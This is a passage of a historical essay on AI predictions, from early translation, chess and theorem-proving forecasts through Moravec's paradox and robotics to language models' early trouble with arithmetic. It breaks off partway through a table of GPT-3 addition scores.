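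Papert's colleague Marvin Minsky had been just as hopeful at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in a review of early AI forecasts. Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long that would take and whether he would live to see it. By the time Pierce died in 2002, newer computers were reading handwriting on cheques and envelopes.

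### Sixty Russian sentences

Pierce played a larger part in machine translation, which had begun with a public success. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that turned more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The operator knew no Russian. The program had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and codes attached to each word showed which rule applied. One rule swapped two words, so that a Russian phrase literally meaning "general major" came out as "major general". Others chose between two English meanings by checking a neighbouring word. The organisers had chosen sentences that these rules could handle.

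Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, told the press that machine translation might be achieved in important fields and several languages in five years, or perhaps three.

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had been MIT's first full-time researcher on machine translation, explained why computers would not be able to produce high-quality translations on their own. In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program couldn't work this out from grammar alone. It would need information about the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and since other sentences depend on other facts, it would eventually need an encyclopedia of everything. Bar-Hillel thought supplying one was hopeless. He had shown that translation, which had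 looked like a closed task with text going in and text coming out, was an open task in the terms used earlier.

Dreyfus quotes another remark of Bar-Hillel's that explains the early optimism. Researchers had quickly solved many problems and thought that only a few remained, but they had solved the simplest ones, and the "few" were very hard. Counting solved problems is a misleading way to measure progress when people solve the easy ones first.

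Pierce chaired the committee that reported on machine translation to the American government in 1966. Its report, known as the ALPAC report, concluded that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. Dreyfus says five government agencies had by then spent about $16 million on the research over ten years. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

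Dostert's predicted date was several decades too early. Bar-Hillel was right about every program of his time and for a long while after. He didn't foresee that programs could acquire the knowledge they needed without anyone writing the encyclopedia. Language models can now choose the right meaning of "pen" because they have learned enough about boxes and pens from ordinary text.

### Simon and Newell's four forecasts

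The most famous predictions in the history of AI come from an after-dinner talk that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 to a society of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and transport. It was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion unless the rules barred it, one would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

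The chess forecast is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, thirty years later than predicted.

The theorem prediction is harder to date, because people disagree about what counts as important and how much of the work the machine has to do. Some readers in the early 1960s thought it was already coming true, because a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter had found an elegant proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Gelernter expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they weren't. A fair date for the first real success is October 1996, when a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A person had posed the question, so the program proved the theorem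 but didn't discover it. Computers have since proved much more important theorems.

The best early candidate for fulfilling Simon and Newell's prediction about music is David Cope's program EMI, which wrote pieces in the style of dead composers. At a concert in Oregon in 1997, an audience heard one piece by Bach, one by EMI and one by a living music professor. The listeners thought EMI's piece was by Bach and the professor's was by the computer. They weren't critics, and counting imitation Bach is a generous reading of the prediction, but this is about as close as any program came before language models.

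The forecast about psychology concerned psychologists' work rather than machines' abilities, so it can't be an order error or a date error in the sense used here. It still failed as a prediction, because although many psychologists took up computer models, most theories in the field never took that form.

All four forecasts had the same deadline, so they did not rank the tasks, but they did imply that computers would succeed at chess, theorem proving and music at about the same time. By the milestones above, computers did so within a year of one another, three decades late. The closeness of the dates is partly luck and partly the choice of milestones, and a stricter judge of music or mathematics would spread them out. Still, the most ridiculed forecast in the field did surprisingly well on everything except the date.

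People who knew chess were unimpressed. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one who laughed at the articles about the program behind the forecast "because I knew too much about chess". Dreyfus reports that the program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. Simon still defended his four predictions in a 1998 email, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

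In the same talk Simon said, without giving a date, that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Looking back at the lecture, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much such well-informed people expected to happen in about ten years.

### Eyes, hands and legs

Simon's reputation has suffered most from his prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from his 1965 book on automation, though Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding passage. Counting from 1965, the deadline was 1985. Machines still can't do all the work a person can do, so the prediction is already off by more than forty years.

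In the sentences that follow, however, Simon gave a quite good ranking of tasks. He expected people to keep the greatest advantage in handling rough and irregular surroundings, some manual jobs, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face services.

Herbert Simon set out his expectations at length in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) brought the neglected essay back to attention. Simon observed that machines had already replaced people as a source of power and in many simple, repetitive jobs that use the eye and hand. People still had the advantage in flexible problem solving, in flexible use of the senses and hands, and in moving on legs over rough ground as well as smooth. He wrote that matching the brain's ability to solve problems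 was "not far off" and that he would be surprised if it took more than ten years, but that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs".

Simon's argument about jobs depends on comparative advantage, the economists' principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. In his example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers. An hour of computer time then saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. While computers are scarce, firms will use them for bookkeeping, and stenographers will become a larger share of their staff, even though computers are also much faster at dictation.

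This makes the essay's numbers about stenographers a forecast about employment rather than about which tasks are hard for machines, but its remark about eyes, hands and legs is plainly about what engineers could build.

Langlois also highlights Simon's explanation of how machines cope with an unpredictable world. People can either build a machine flexible enough for its surroundings or simplify the surroundings to suit the machine. Langlois gives the example of railway companies, which laid track because a locomotive can't cross rough country as a walker can. This is why a factory can be full of machines long before a machine can tidy a kitchen, and why automation on an assembly line is little evidence of how well robots can see and handle objects.

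Simon's statements of 1960 together imply that computers would match the brain's problem solving by about 1970 and do everything else people could do by about 1980. Both dates were badly wrong, but he got the order right nearly thirty years before Moravec's paradox had a name. His mistake about the tasks was to treat problem solving as one thing, although his own list of lasting human advantages included some unstructured problem solving. He expected computers to master logic, chess, calculus and running a company within the decade. They mastered the closed tasks one after another, while the open ones remained out of reach for half a century.

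Others besides Simon saw this. At the 1961 panel, Shannon agreed with Pierce that long numerical calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually hard. He suspected that recognition and translation would need a different type of computer, one in which no single part did an easily described job. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, went further in a 1962 paper that Muehlhauser quotes. Good thought the main problem was to get a machine as far as the undeveloped intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts. Getting from the lizard to a baby would take a lot more money but little new thinking, and getting from there to a baby Newton would take only a small percentage more money. He guessed that all of this would happen by 1978.

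The wildest forecast of the period may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine within three to eight years that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Minsky denied having said it as soon as it appeared, and the article contains many other errors, including giving Turing's first name as Ronald, so the quotation is weak evidence that he couldn't tell hard tasks from easy ones. His authenticated view, from 1967, was that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, which was wrong about the timing but didn't rank tasks by difficulty.

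### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Dreyfus wrote his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had also employed Newell. He saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition: a dramatic early success, then unexpected difficulty, then silence. He thought the cause in each field was that people handle information in ways researchers could not program, and that the first successes came from tasks that happened not to require them.

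Dreyfus named three human abilities that he said programs lacked. The first, fringe consciousness, is the vague awareness of a whole situation that lets a chess player notice an undefended rook without checking every piece. The second is the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. The third, tolerance of ambiguity, lets a listener settle on one meaning of a sentence without first listing all the others. He then sorted intelligent activities into four types and argued that programs could manage only two of them, rote association and simple formal problems. He thought everyday language was out of reach because nobody can list all the facts that might bear on it. He put chess out of reach too, because it has too many possible moves to count through and programs couldn't see where to look, as human players do. Progress on either, he wrote, would have to wait for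 "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known example was the brain.

AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's criticism. Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had concealed his difficulties. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers would not play chess.

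That is true of Dreyfus's remarks about existing programs, and his loss to Mac Hack mostly showed that he was not a strong chess player. But the claim is harder to reconcile with his theory, which placed serious chess, like conversation, beyond the reach of digital computers. Deep Blue ran on digital hardware, had nothing like fringe consciousness, and won by counting out possible moves. So Dreyfus made an order error. He grouped chess, a closed task, with open ones because people do both by intuition, but a machine could play chess quite differently.

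Dreyfus was right about language and recognition for decades, and his reasons hold up. Muehlhauser expected the paper to be poor but found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct and impressive in hindsight. He notes that Dreyfus often writes "digital computer" when referring to a computer running the symbolic programs of the day. The imprecision matters now because the neural networks that learned to recognise cats and hold conversations run on digital computers, although they work more as Dreyfus and Shannon thought such machines would have to, without readable rules.

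James Lighthill's 1973 report reached a similar verdict without philosophical arguments. He divided the field into three parts. He considered automation for particular purposes and computer modelling of the brain useful. The third part, building general-purpose robots, was supposed to connect the other two, but he thought it had failed to. He thought the best programs succeeded because people had written into them their knowledge of one narrow subject, and he rated chess programs at the level of a decent club player.

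British support for AI shrank to a couple of universities afterwards, though histories differ on how deep the slump was elsewhere. Lighthill's point about narrow knowledge soon looked like good advice. In the 1980s companies made money from "expert systems", programs containing the rules of one trade. By 1986 one that configured orders at the computer maker DEC was saving an estimated 40 million dollars a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

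### Chess up to 1997

The young researchers of the 1950s cared about chess because they believed that whoever found the essence of great chess would have found "the core of human intellectual behavior". The phrase comes from a 1983 book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes. The same belief could support opposite predictions. Simon thought chess was nearly solved and concluded that intelligence would soon follow, while the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought intelligence was a long way off and concluded that championship chess was too.

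In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. A program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might reply to an invitation to play that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He gave no date, so his error was only about order. He expected computers to converse about poetry before they beat the world chess champion, or at least at about the same time, but they beat the champion about a quarter of a century earlier.

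Others did better by looking at how programs were improving. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. In 1989 a program called Deep Thought beat him 4–0. At about that time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in the programs' ratings and forecast that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. Kasparov's skill at chess did not help him predict the programs' progress. Asked in 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way", and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.

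The programs had mainly needed more speed. Deep Blue followed the outline Shannon had given in 1950, searching some moves ahead and scoring the positions it reached. Its special chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With 30 legal moves at each turn, 36 billion positions cover only about seven turns, counting each player's move separately (30⁷ is about 22 billion). But a program can skip most positions, because once it has found one reply that ruins a move, it needn't look at the other replies to that move. In the best case this doubles the depth for the same amount of work, to about fourteen turns. Deep Blue usually managed around twelve and followed some sequences of moves much further.

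Simon got the date wrong because he expected his own approach to need only moderate improvement. His 1958 program tried to choose a few promising moves, as a person would. The machine that won did far less of this selection and vastly more arithmetic, and nobody could have built it in 1957 at any price. In a 1994 interview that Langlois mentions, Simon said that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. That was about right, because he had predicted ten years in 1957 and the machine won in 1997, forty years later.

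Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½. It could not see the board or pick up a piece, so one of its engineers sat opposite Kasparov and made its moves.

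## Why did seeing and moving prove harder than chess and calculus?

Deep Blue needed somebody to move its pieces. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had described the same problem in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). He noted that his university had built two desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level, while robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable device for finding and moving the pieces. This was an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation in his book *Mind Children* three years earlier that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than to make them see and move like one-year-olds.

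Moravec gave two reasons, that computers were far too slow for vision and that evolution had given people an enormous head start at it. Roboticists have since added a third, that machines have had very few examples of movement to learn from.

### Five hours to cross a room

Moravec met the problem as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, when he programmed a robot called the Cart. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stanford Cart in 1979* describes how it worked. The Cart carried a television camera and had a radio link to a large computer. The camera slid from side to side and took pictures from several positions. A near object shifts more between two pictures than a far one (an object at half the distance shifts twice as much), so the program could calculate an object's distance from its shift. It did this for a few dozen corners of objects, put them on a three-dimensional map,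 planned a path round them and drove the Cart one metre. Then the Cart stopped, and the program repeated the process with new pictures.

Moravec's *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (1981) reports that the Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre. A 20-metre course took about five hours. Even at that speed, the Cart blundered every few tens of metres, and nobody had a better robot of its kind.

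The main difficulty was the size of the pictures. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec recalled that each one was a mosaic of a million points. The computer needed seconds just to go through every point once, minutes to find a few patterns, and hours to fully match the views from two eyes. A chess program has a much smaller input, the contents of 64 squares.

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers. Moravec judged that the reasoning programs on these computers did about as well as first-year university students, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

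### Robots that react

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, thought researchers had started with the wrong part of the problem. The usual robot program turned the camera's picture into a list of named things and their positions, reasoned about the list, and then acted. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks objected that no single list suits every task. In a standard exercise of the time, a monkey has to use a box to reach some bananas. A program can solve this from a list of boxes, bananas and what is above what, but the same list doesn't help it decide whether the bananas are rotten.

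Brooks's robots kept no such list. They read their sensors again and again, because "the world is its own best model". He built their programs in layers, each connecting the sensors directly to the wheels. In his first robot, Allen, the bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object. The push weakened with the square of the distance, and the robot moved in the direction of the sum of all the pushes. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then scurry away. A second layer chose a random direction every ten seconds and added that to the sum. A third looked for distant places and steered towards them, while the bottom layer went on avoiding obstacles.

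Two more of his robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars, each with four sensors that detected only whether something was close. The cars wandered about, chased moving objects and stopped before hitting them. Their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates and ran at a few hundred steps a second, thousands of times slower than the Cart's computer.

So some kinds of movement need hardly any computing. Tom and Jerry managed with so little because they never had to recognise anything, and their sensors gave the same signal for a shoe and a table leg. A robot that has to fetch the shoe needs the kind of vision that made the Cart so slow.

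### A million operations a second

Moravec estimated how far computers fell short of the speed they needed, and *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports on edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.

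Moravec could only estimate the rest of the brain by scaling up from the retina. In *Mind Children* he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion (10^13) operations a second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10^14) operations a second.

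AI researchers' computers, meanwhile, ran at about a million operations a second for decades. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that the technology was improving but researchers got the benefit as lower prices. A computer equal to a million-dollar machine from the 1970s cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. At a million operations a second, a computer needs 10^9 ÷ 10^6 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to do what the retina does in one second. To do what the whole brain does in one second, it would need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, by the 1988 estimate, and more than three years by the later one.

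The figure for the whole brain is uncertain. Moravec checked it against Deep Blue, whose special chips he rated at 3 trillion operations a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This check is weak, because nobody has measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply. Erdil instead assumes 100 trillion connections between neurons, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. But the computers of the 1970s were millions of times slower than the brain on any of these estimates.

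John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed completely. He held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new ideas, and he joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs a vast amount of computing to match a person at a task, its designers don't understand how the task works. He thought Deep Blue made up for this lack of understanding by using many millions of times as much computation as a human player.

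The two men agreed on how computer power would grow but differed over whether the extra power would matter. When Harvard University Press asked McCarthy in 1986 for an opinion on the manuscript of *Mind Children*, he recommended publication and called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" (McCarthy 1986, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*).

### What evolution had already built

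Moravec's other explanation was that sight looks easy only because everyone has it. For hundreds of millions of years, he argued, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it.

Moravec contrasted seeing and moving with arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand and reached 707 digits in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated in 1991 that average computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

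This argument depends on using people as the standard. A vision program looks bad if it falls short of human sight, which evolution has been improving since before the dinosaurs, whereas even a mediocre arithmetic program can beat people at sums.

Brooks used the same history to decide what to build first. By his dates, about three billion years passed between the first single cells and the first fish and insects, and another 450 million or so before people appeared in roughly their present form. Farming, writing and expert knowledge all belong to the last 19,000 years. He concluded that language and reasoning must be rather simple once a creature can move about and react to its surroundings. He also considered the opposite reading, that the invention of symbols sped everything up and researchers could therefore start with them. He rejected it because robots built around symbols performed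 worse than his own. The dates can't show which reading is right, because much of the time they cover went into the evolution of cell chemistry, which a robot doesn't need.

Erdil thinks a skill should be hard for machines to match only if it is old and doing it better brought more surviving offspring. Communication between animals is very old, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people can. He argues that natural selection did little to improve communication because an animal gains little from doing it well when the rest of its species does it badly. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while language and mathematics are too new to meet the first.

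He also argues that the size of the genome limits what evolution can have contributed. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes (Erdil gives 400). If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections holds one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, over 100,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to describe the finished brain. It can only specify a general layout, a way of learning and some basic instincts, and the child has to learn the rest.

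Moravec made the same comparison in 1998. He wrote that an insect's genome is large enough to specify every connection between its hundred thousand neurons, but a person's genome is much too small to do the same. This is in tension with his earlier description, in *Mind Children*, of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain. A one-year-old has also had a year of practice, and according to Erdil, evolution mainly provided the ability to learn so much from it.

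### Whether reasoning can be separated

Moravec, Brooks and Erdil all treat reasoning as a distinct skill that evolution added late. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that reasoning is a distinct skill. Moravec had praised programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks, as examples of machine reasoning. Narayanan answers that such programs worked only where somebody had supplied a complete set of rules, and that real problems also call for common sense, which machines lacked. He suggests that if reasoning is built on abilities that animals acquired over hundreds of millions of years, a machine may not be able to learn it without them. Chess and calculus would then have been easy for computers because they are closed tasks, regardless of how recently people took them up.

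Moravec had already accepted part of this. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and thought it worked only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supported it. He still expected machines to reason without that support, at least in narrow subjects.

Language models make it hard to argue that reasoning needs a body. They learned mainly from text, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have passed professional examinations and solved open problems in mathematics. Narayanan had described reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research as "very much unsolved", which is out of date for mathematics. His distinction between closed and open tasks holds up better, since proofs can be checked in a way that most legal arguments can't. The models also learned from the writing of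 people with bodies, which is full of what those people know about boxes, pens and falling objects.

### Pictures in 2012

Computer vision gave the first good test of these explanations. In a 2012 contest based on Li's ImageNet collection, programs trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with an error rate of 15.3%. The best rival entry had 26.2%, and the previous year's winner had 25.8%. By 2015 the best networks had error rates below 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised on the categories.

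The Toronto network had 60 million weights, and training it took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Graphics cards draw a scene by doing hundreds of simple calculations at once. This also suits neural networks, because training one is mostly multiplying and adding long lists of numbers.

These events support Moravec's argument about computing power. Narayanan points out that researchers had largely worked out the science behind these networks in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but began using graphics processors for AI only around the time of the breakthrough. Training the Toronto network required roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken a computer doing a million operations a second about 16,000 years.

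McCarthy was right about an easier task, reading handwritten digits. The short program described earlier has about 80,000 weights, so it needs about 80,000 multiplications to read one digit. A 1970s computer could have done that in about a second once somebody had trained the network and loaded its weights, so what was missing was largely the method. Nobody has yet found a method for ordinary photographs that would run on McCarthy's machines. Faster computers alone were not enough, because the network for photographs also needed more than a million pictures that people had labelled by hand.

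The evolutionary explanation fits the record less well. Sight is hundreds of millions of years older than speech and has been under much heavier selection, so on this explanation machines should have learned to converse first. Instead, they matched people at naming objects in photographs several years before they could hold a fluent conversation. Erdil can fairly reply that he also counts the supply of data, and that labelled photographs were plentiful, but then the age of a skill is not enough to predict the order in which machines learn skills.

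Brooks would say that naming objects is only a small part of seeing. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018) describes a self-driving car's vision system that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign after someone stuck a few pieces of black and white tape on it. A person would at least have noticed that the sign was red. The brain corrects for lighting, so people can see that a sign is red in shadow or at sunset, though the light reaching the eye may not be red then. Brooks thought that human perception relies on perhaps a hundred such tricks, and that the labels in training data don't teach most of them.

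### Socks, keys and eggs

Moving has proved harder than naming pictures. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of household jobs, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, published by the company Physical Intelligence in December 2025, reports that the company's robots won gold in three events, by going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan, and silver in the other two, by turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. On average they succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task.

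The robots run on a neural network that turns camera pictures and an instruction into movements. The company first trained it on many different robot tasks, then gave it extra training on examples of each new job, usually under nine hours' worth. For comparison, the company gave the same sort of extra training to a standard network that had learned from pictures and text but not from robots. That network never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average.

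The company concludes that Moravec's paradox comes mostly from missing data. People have written enough on the web for a network to learn what a greasy pan is, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing one. They couldn't, because that knowledge is tacit. Minsky had long argued that we are least aware of what our minds do best. The comparison is good evidence that experience with robots matters, but it comes from a company whose business is supplying that experience, and it included only two amounts, a lot and none.

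Experts disagree somewhat about how much robots' hands are to blame. Brooks noted in 2018 that a gripper his company had recently sold worked the same way as one he had programmed at Stanford in 1977, with two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. But he also pointed out that a person using a cheap plastic reach grabber, with two fingers and no sense of touch at the tips, is more dexterous than any robot hand ever built. This suggests that the control is a bigger problem than the hand. Results from 2025 mostly support this view. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers could do with vision alone, and the robots he saw at Physical Intelligence had no force sensors.

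Zador and colleagues emphasize the body more. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and springy tendons and muscles handle part of the control before the brain gets involved. Most robots are rigid, and separate teams design their hardware and software. Physical Intelligence's failures on two gold-medal tasks do seem to come from the robot's hand. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which Holson's rules did not allow.

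A success rate of 52% is remarkable for tasks no robot had been shown doing before, but it is far below what a useful servant would need. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, written in 2008, Moravec reported that industrial customers wanted a mobile robot to run for at least six months before anything went wrong. They routinely sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. A household robot doing twelve chores a day would do about 2,200 in six months. It would need a success rate of 99.97% on each chore to have an even chance of finishing them all without a failure.

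Other reports from the past year or so are less optimistic than the company's. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, a summary of a research project at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that robots still could not match a toddler's dexterity. In October 2026 Zador and colleagues wrote that the most capable robot in a typical household was a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture and regularly needs rescuing. They also wrote that no existing system could go into an unfamiliar kitchen, crack an egg, separate the yolk from the white and make an omelette. These reports are consistent with the Robot Olympics, because Physical Intelligence's robots had practised each job for hours, while a robot in a stranger's kitchen has to cope with pans, hobs and cupboards it has never encountered, and can't undo a mistake once it has cracked the egg.

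The same difference helps to explain why humanoid robots that can do backflips still struggle to climb stairs or fetch a glass of water, a problem that speakers at a conference warned about, according to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). A backflip on a flat floor mainly involves the robot's own body, which its engineers know in detail. They know much less about the next staircase the robot meets or how full the glass will be.

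Robots transformed car manufacturing long ago, in factories laid out to suit them. In the warehouses Brooks described in 2018, robots could bring the right shelves to one spot, but a person still had to take each item off the shelf and pack it, despite a strong financial incentive to automate the job.

### Moravec's dates

Moravec published forecasts for about thirty years, and several of them have now come due.

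| Year of forecast | What Moravec expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Humanlike performance in as little as ten years, from a crash programme linking millions of microprocessors | Nobody paid for the programme |
| 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second from a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 | A $700 graphics card passed this in 2017 |
| 1991 | General-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, some of which would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals | No such robot was on sale by late 2026 |
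| 1998 | Small robot vacuum cleaners for the home by 2005 | The Roomba went on sale in 2002 |
| 2008 | Robots by 2010 that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage | Homes got only the vacuuming |

He predicted the progress of computers very well and that of robots badly, which counts against the view that a lack of computing power was the main thing holding robots back. In 1991 he thought that the first general-purpose robots would need a billion operations a second. An ordinary PC could do that by 2002, but no such robot appeared. By 2008, when desktop computers could already do 10 billion, he had raised the requirement to 20 billion. A graphics card sold in 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly 100 trillion, his estimate for a whole human brain, but robots still have trouble making an omelette.

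Moravec said in 2008 that if his assumption was wrong, people would someday find skills that robots could not manage even with enough computing power to match the whole brain, and would then have to look for the ability that computers lacked. People have now found such skills, but the jump from 0% to 52% at Physical Intelligence suggests that at least some of what robots lack is practice.

Taking out the garbage, one of the chores he expected robots to do by 2010, appears again in a second set of challenges by Holson. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson offers a silver medal to a robot that can pull the bag from the bin, carry it through a door, down two or three steps and through a gate, put it in the outdoor bin and take that bin to the kerb.

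Moravec also got the order wrong, even though the paradox is named after him. In 1991 he predicted that robots would have the abilities of a reptile from 2000, learn like a small mammal from 2010, imagine their actions in advance like a monkey from 2020, and reason like a person from 2030. He knew that programs could already reason in narrow subjects, but he complained that they had no common sense. A medical program, for example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He expected robots to solve this problem. A robot that worked in kitchens would build up a detailed model of knives, cups and taps, which a reasoning program could then use.

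On that plan, machines would have been cleaning bathrooms about thirty years before they could reason about everyday life. Language models got much of their common sense from text instead, and by 2026 they could explain how to clean a bathroom, while no robot on sale could reliably do it. Brooks had made a similar bet in 1990, when he hypothesized that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. He expected this approach to lead to far more ambitious systems than typed input and output could.

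## Why did neural networks learn to converse before they could multiply?

The language models that learned common sense from text were at first bad at arithmetic, which computers had done almost perfectly since the 1940s. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 could write short news articles that readers could barely tell from real ones, but it gave the wrong answer about nine times in ten when adding two five-digit numbers. When Turing proposed his conversation test in 1950, he assumed that a machine able to talk could also add.

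The ordinary chips that run a neural network multiply and add correctly, but the network can't pass a typed sum to the chips to calculate. It receives the sum as text and has to learn from examples what text should follow.

### Early doubts about thinking computers and sums

Douglas Hofstadter was wrong about chess, but in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and correctly answered "Perhaps not". Brain cells do complicated calculations all the time, but nobody can load a grocery bill directly into their own neurons to get the total. He saw no reason why an intelligent program should have better access to its hardware. For such a program the number 2 would be a concept, as it is for people, linked to couples, dominoes and evenness, and these associations would slow down its adding.

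A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math*, reached the same idea from the way people learn. A hobbyist can build a simple adding circuit in a weekend, but children spend years learning to add, and adults still add slowly and make mistakes. The opening post suggested that a program that learned other skills first might end up with an equally roundabout way of adding. One reply pointed out that researchers were already using addition as a standard test for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, because they did it so badly. Another answered that, with training, these networks could become much better at addition than people.

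Several readers thought the problem trivial because the program could use a calculator. A defender of the post objected that this gives the program no special advantage, since people can use calculators too. A later reader commented just below one of the calculator suggestions that "this is true."

### What GPT-3 and GPT-4 got wrong

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports how the model did on 2,000 random problems of each kind. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. GPT-3 did much better when the prompt began with a few solved examples. The table gives rounded scores, and those for prompts without examples come from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

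| Problem | Correct after examples | Correct without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 2-digit numbers | 100% | 77% |
| Adding 3-digit numbers | 80% | 34% |
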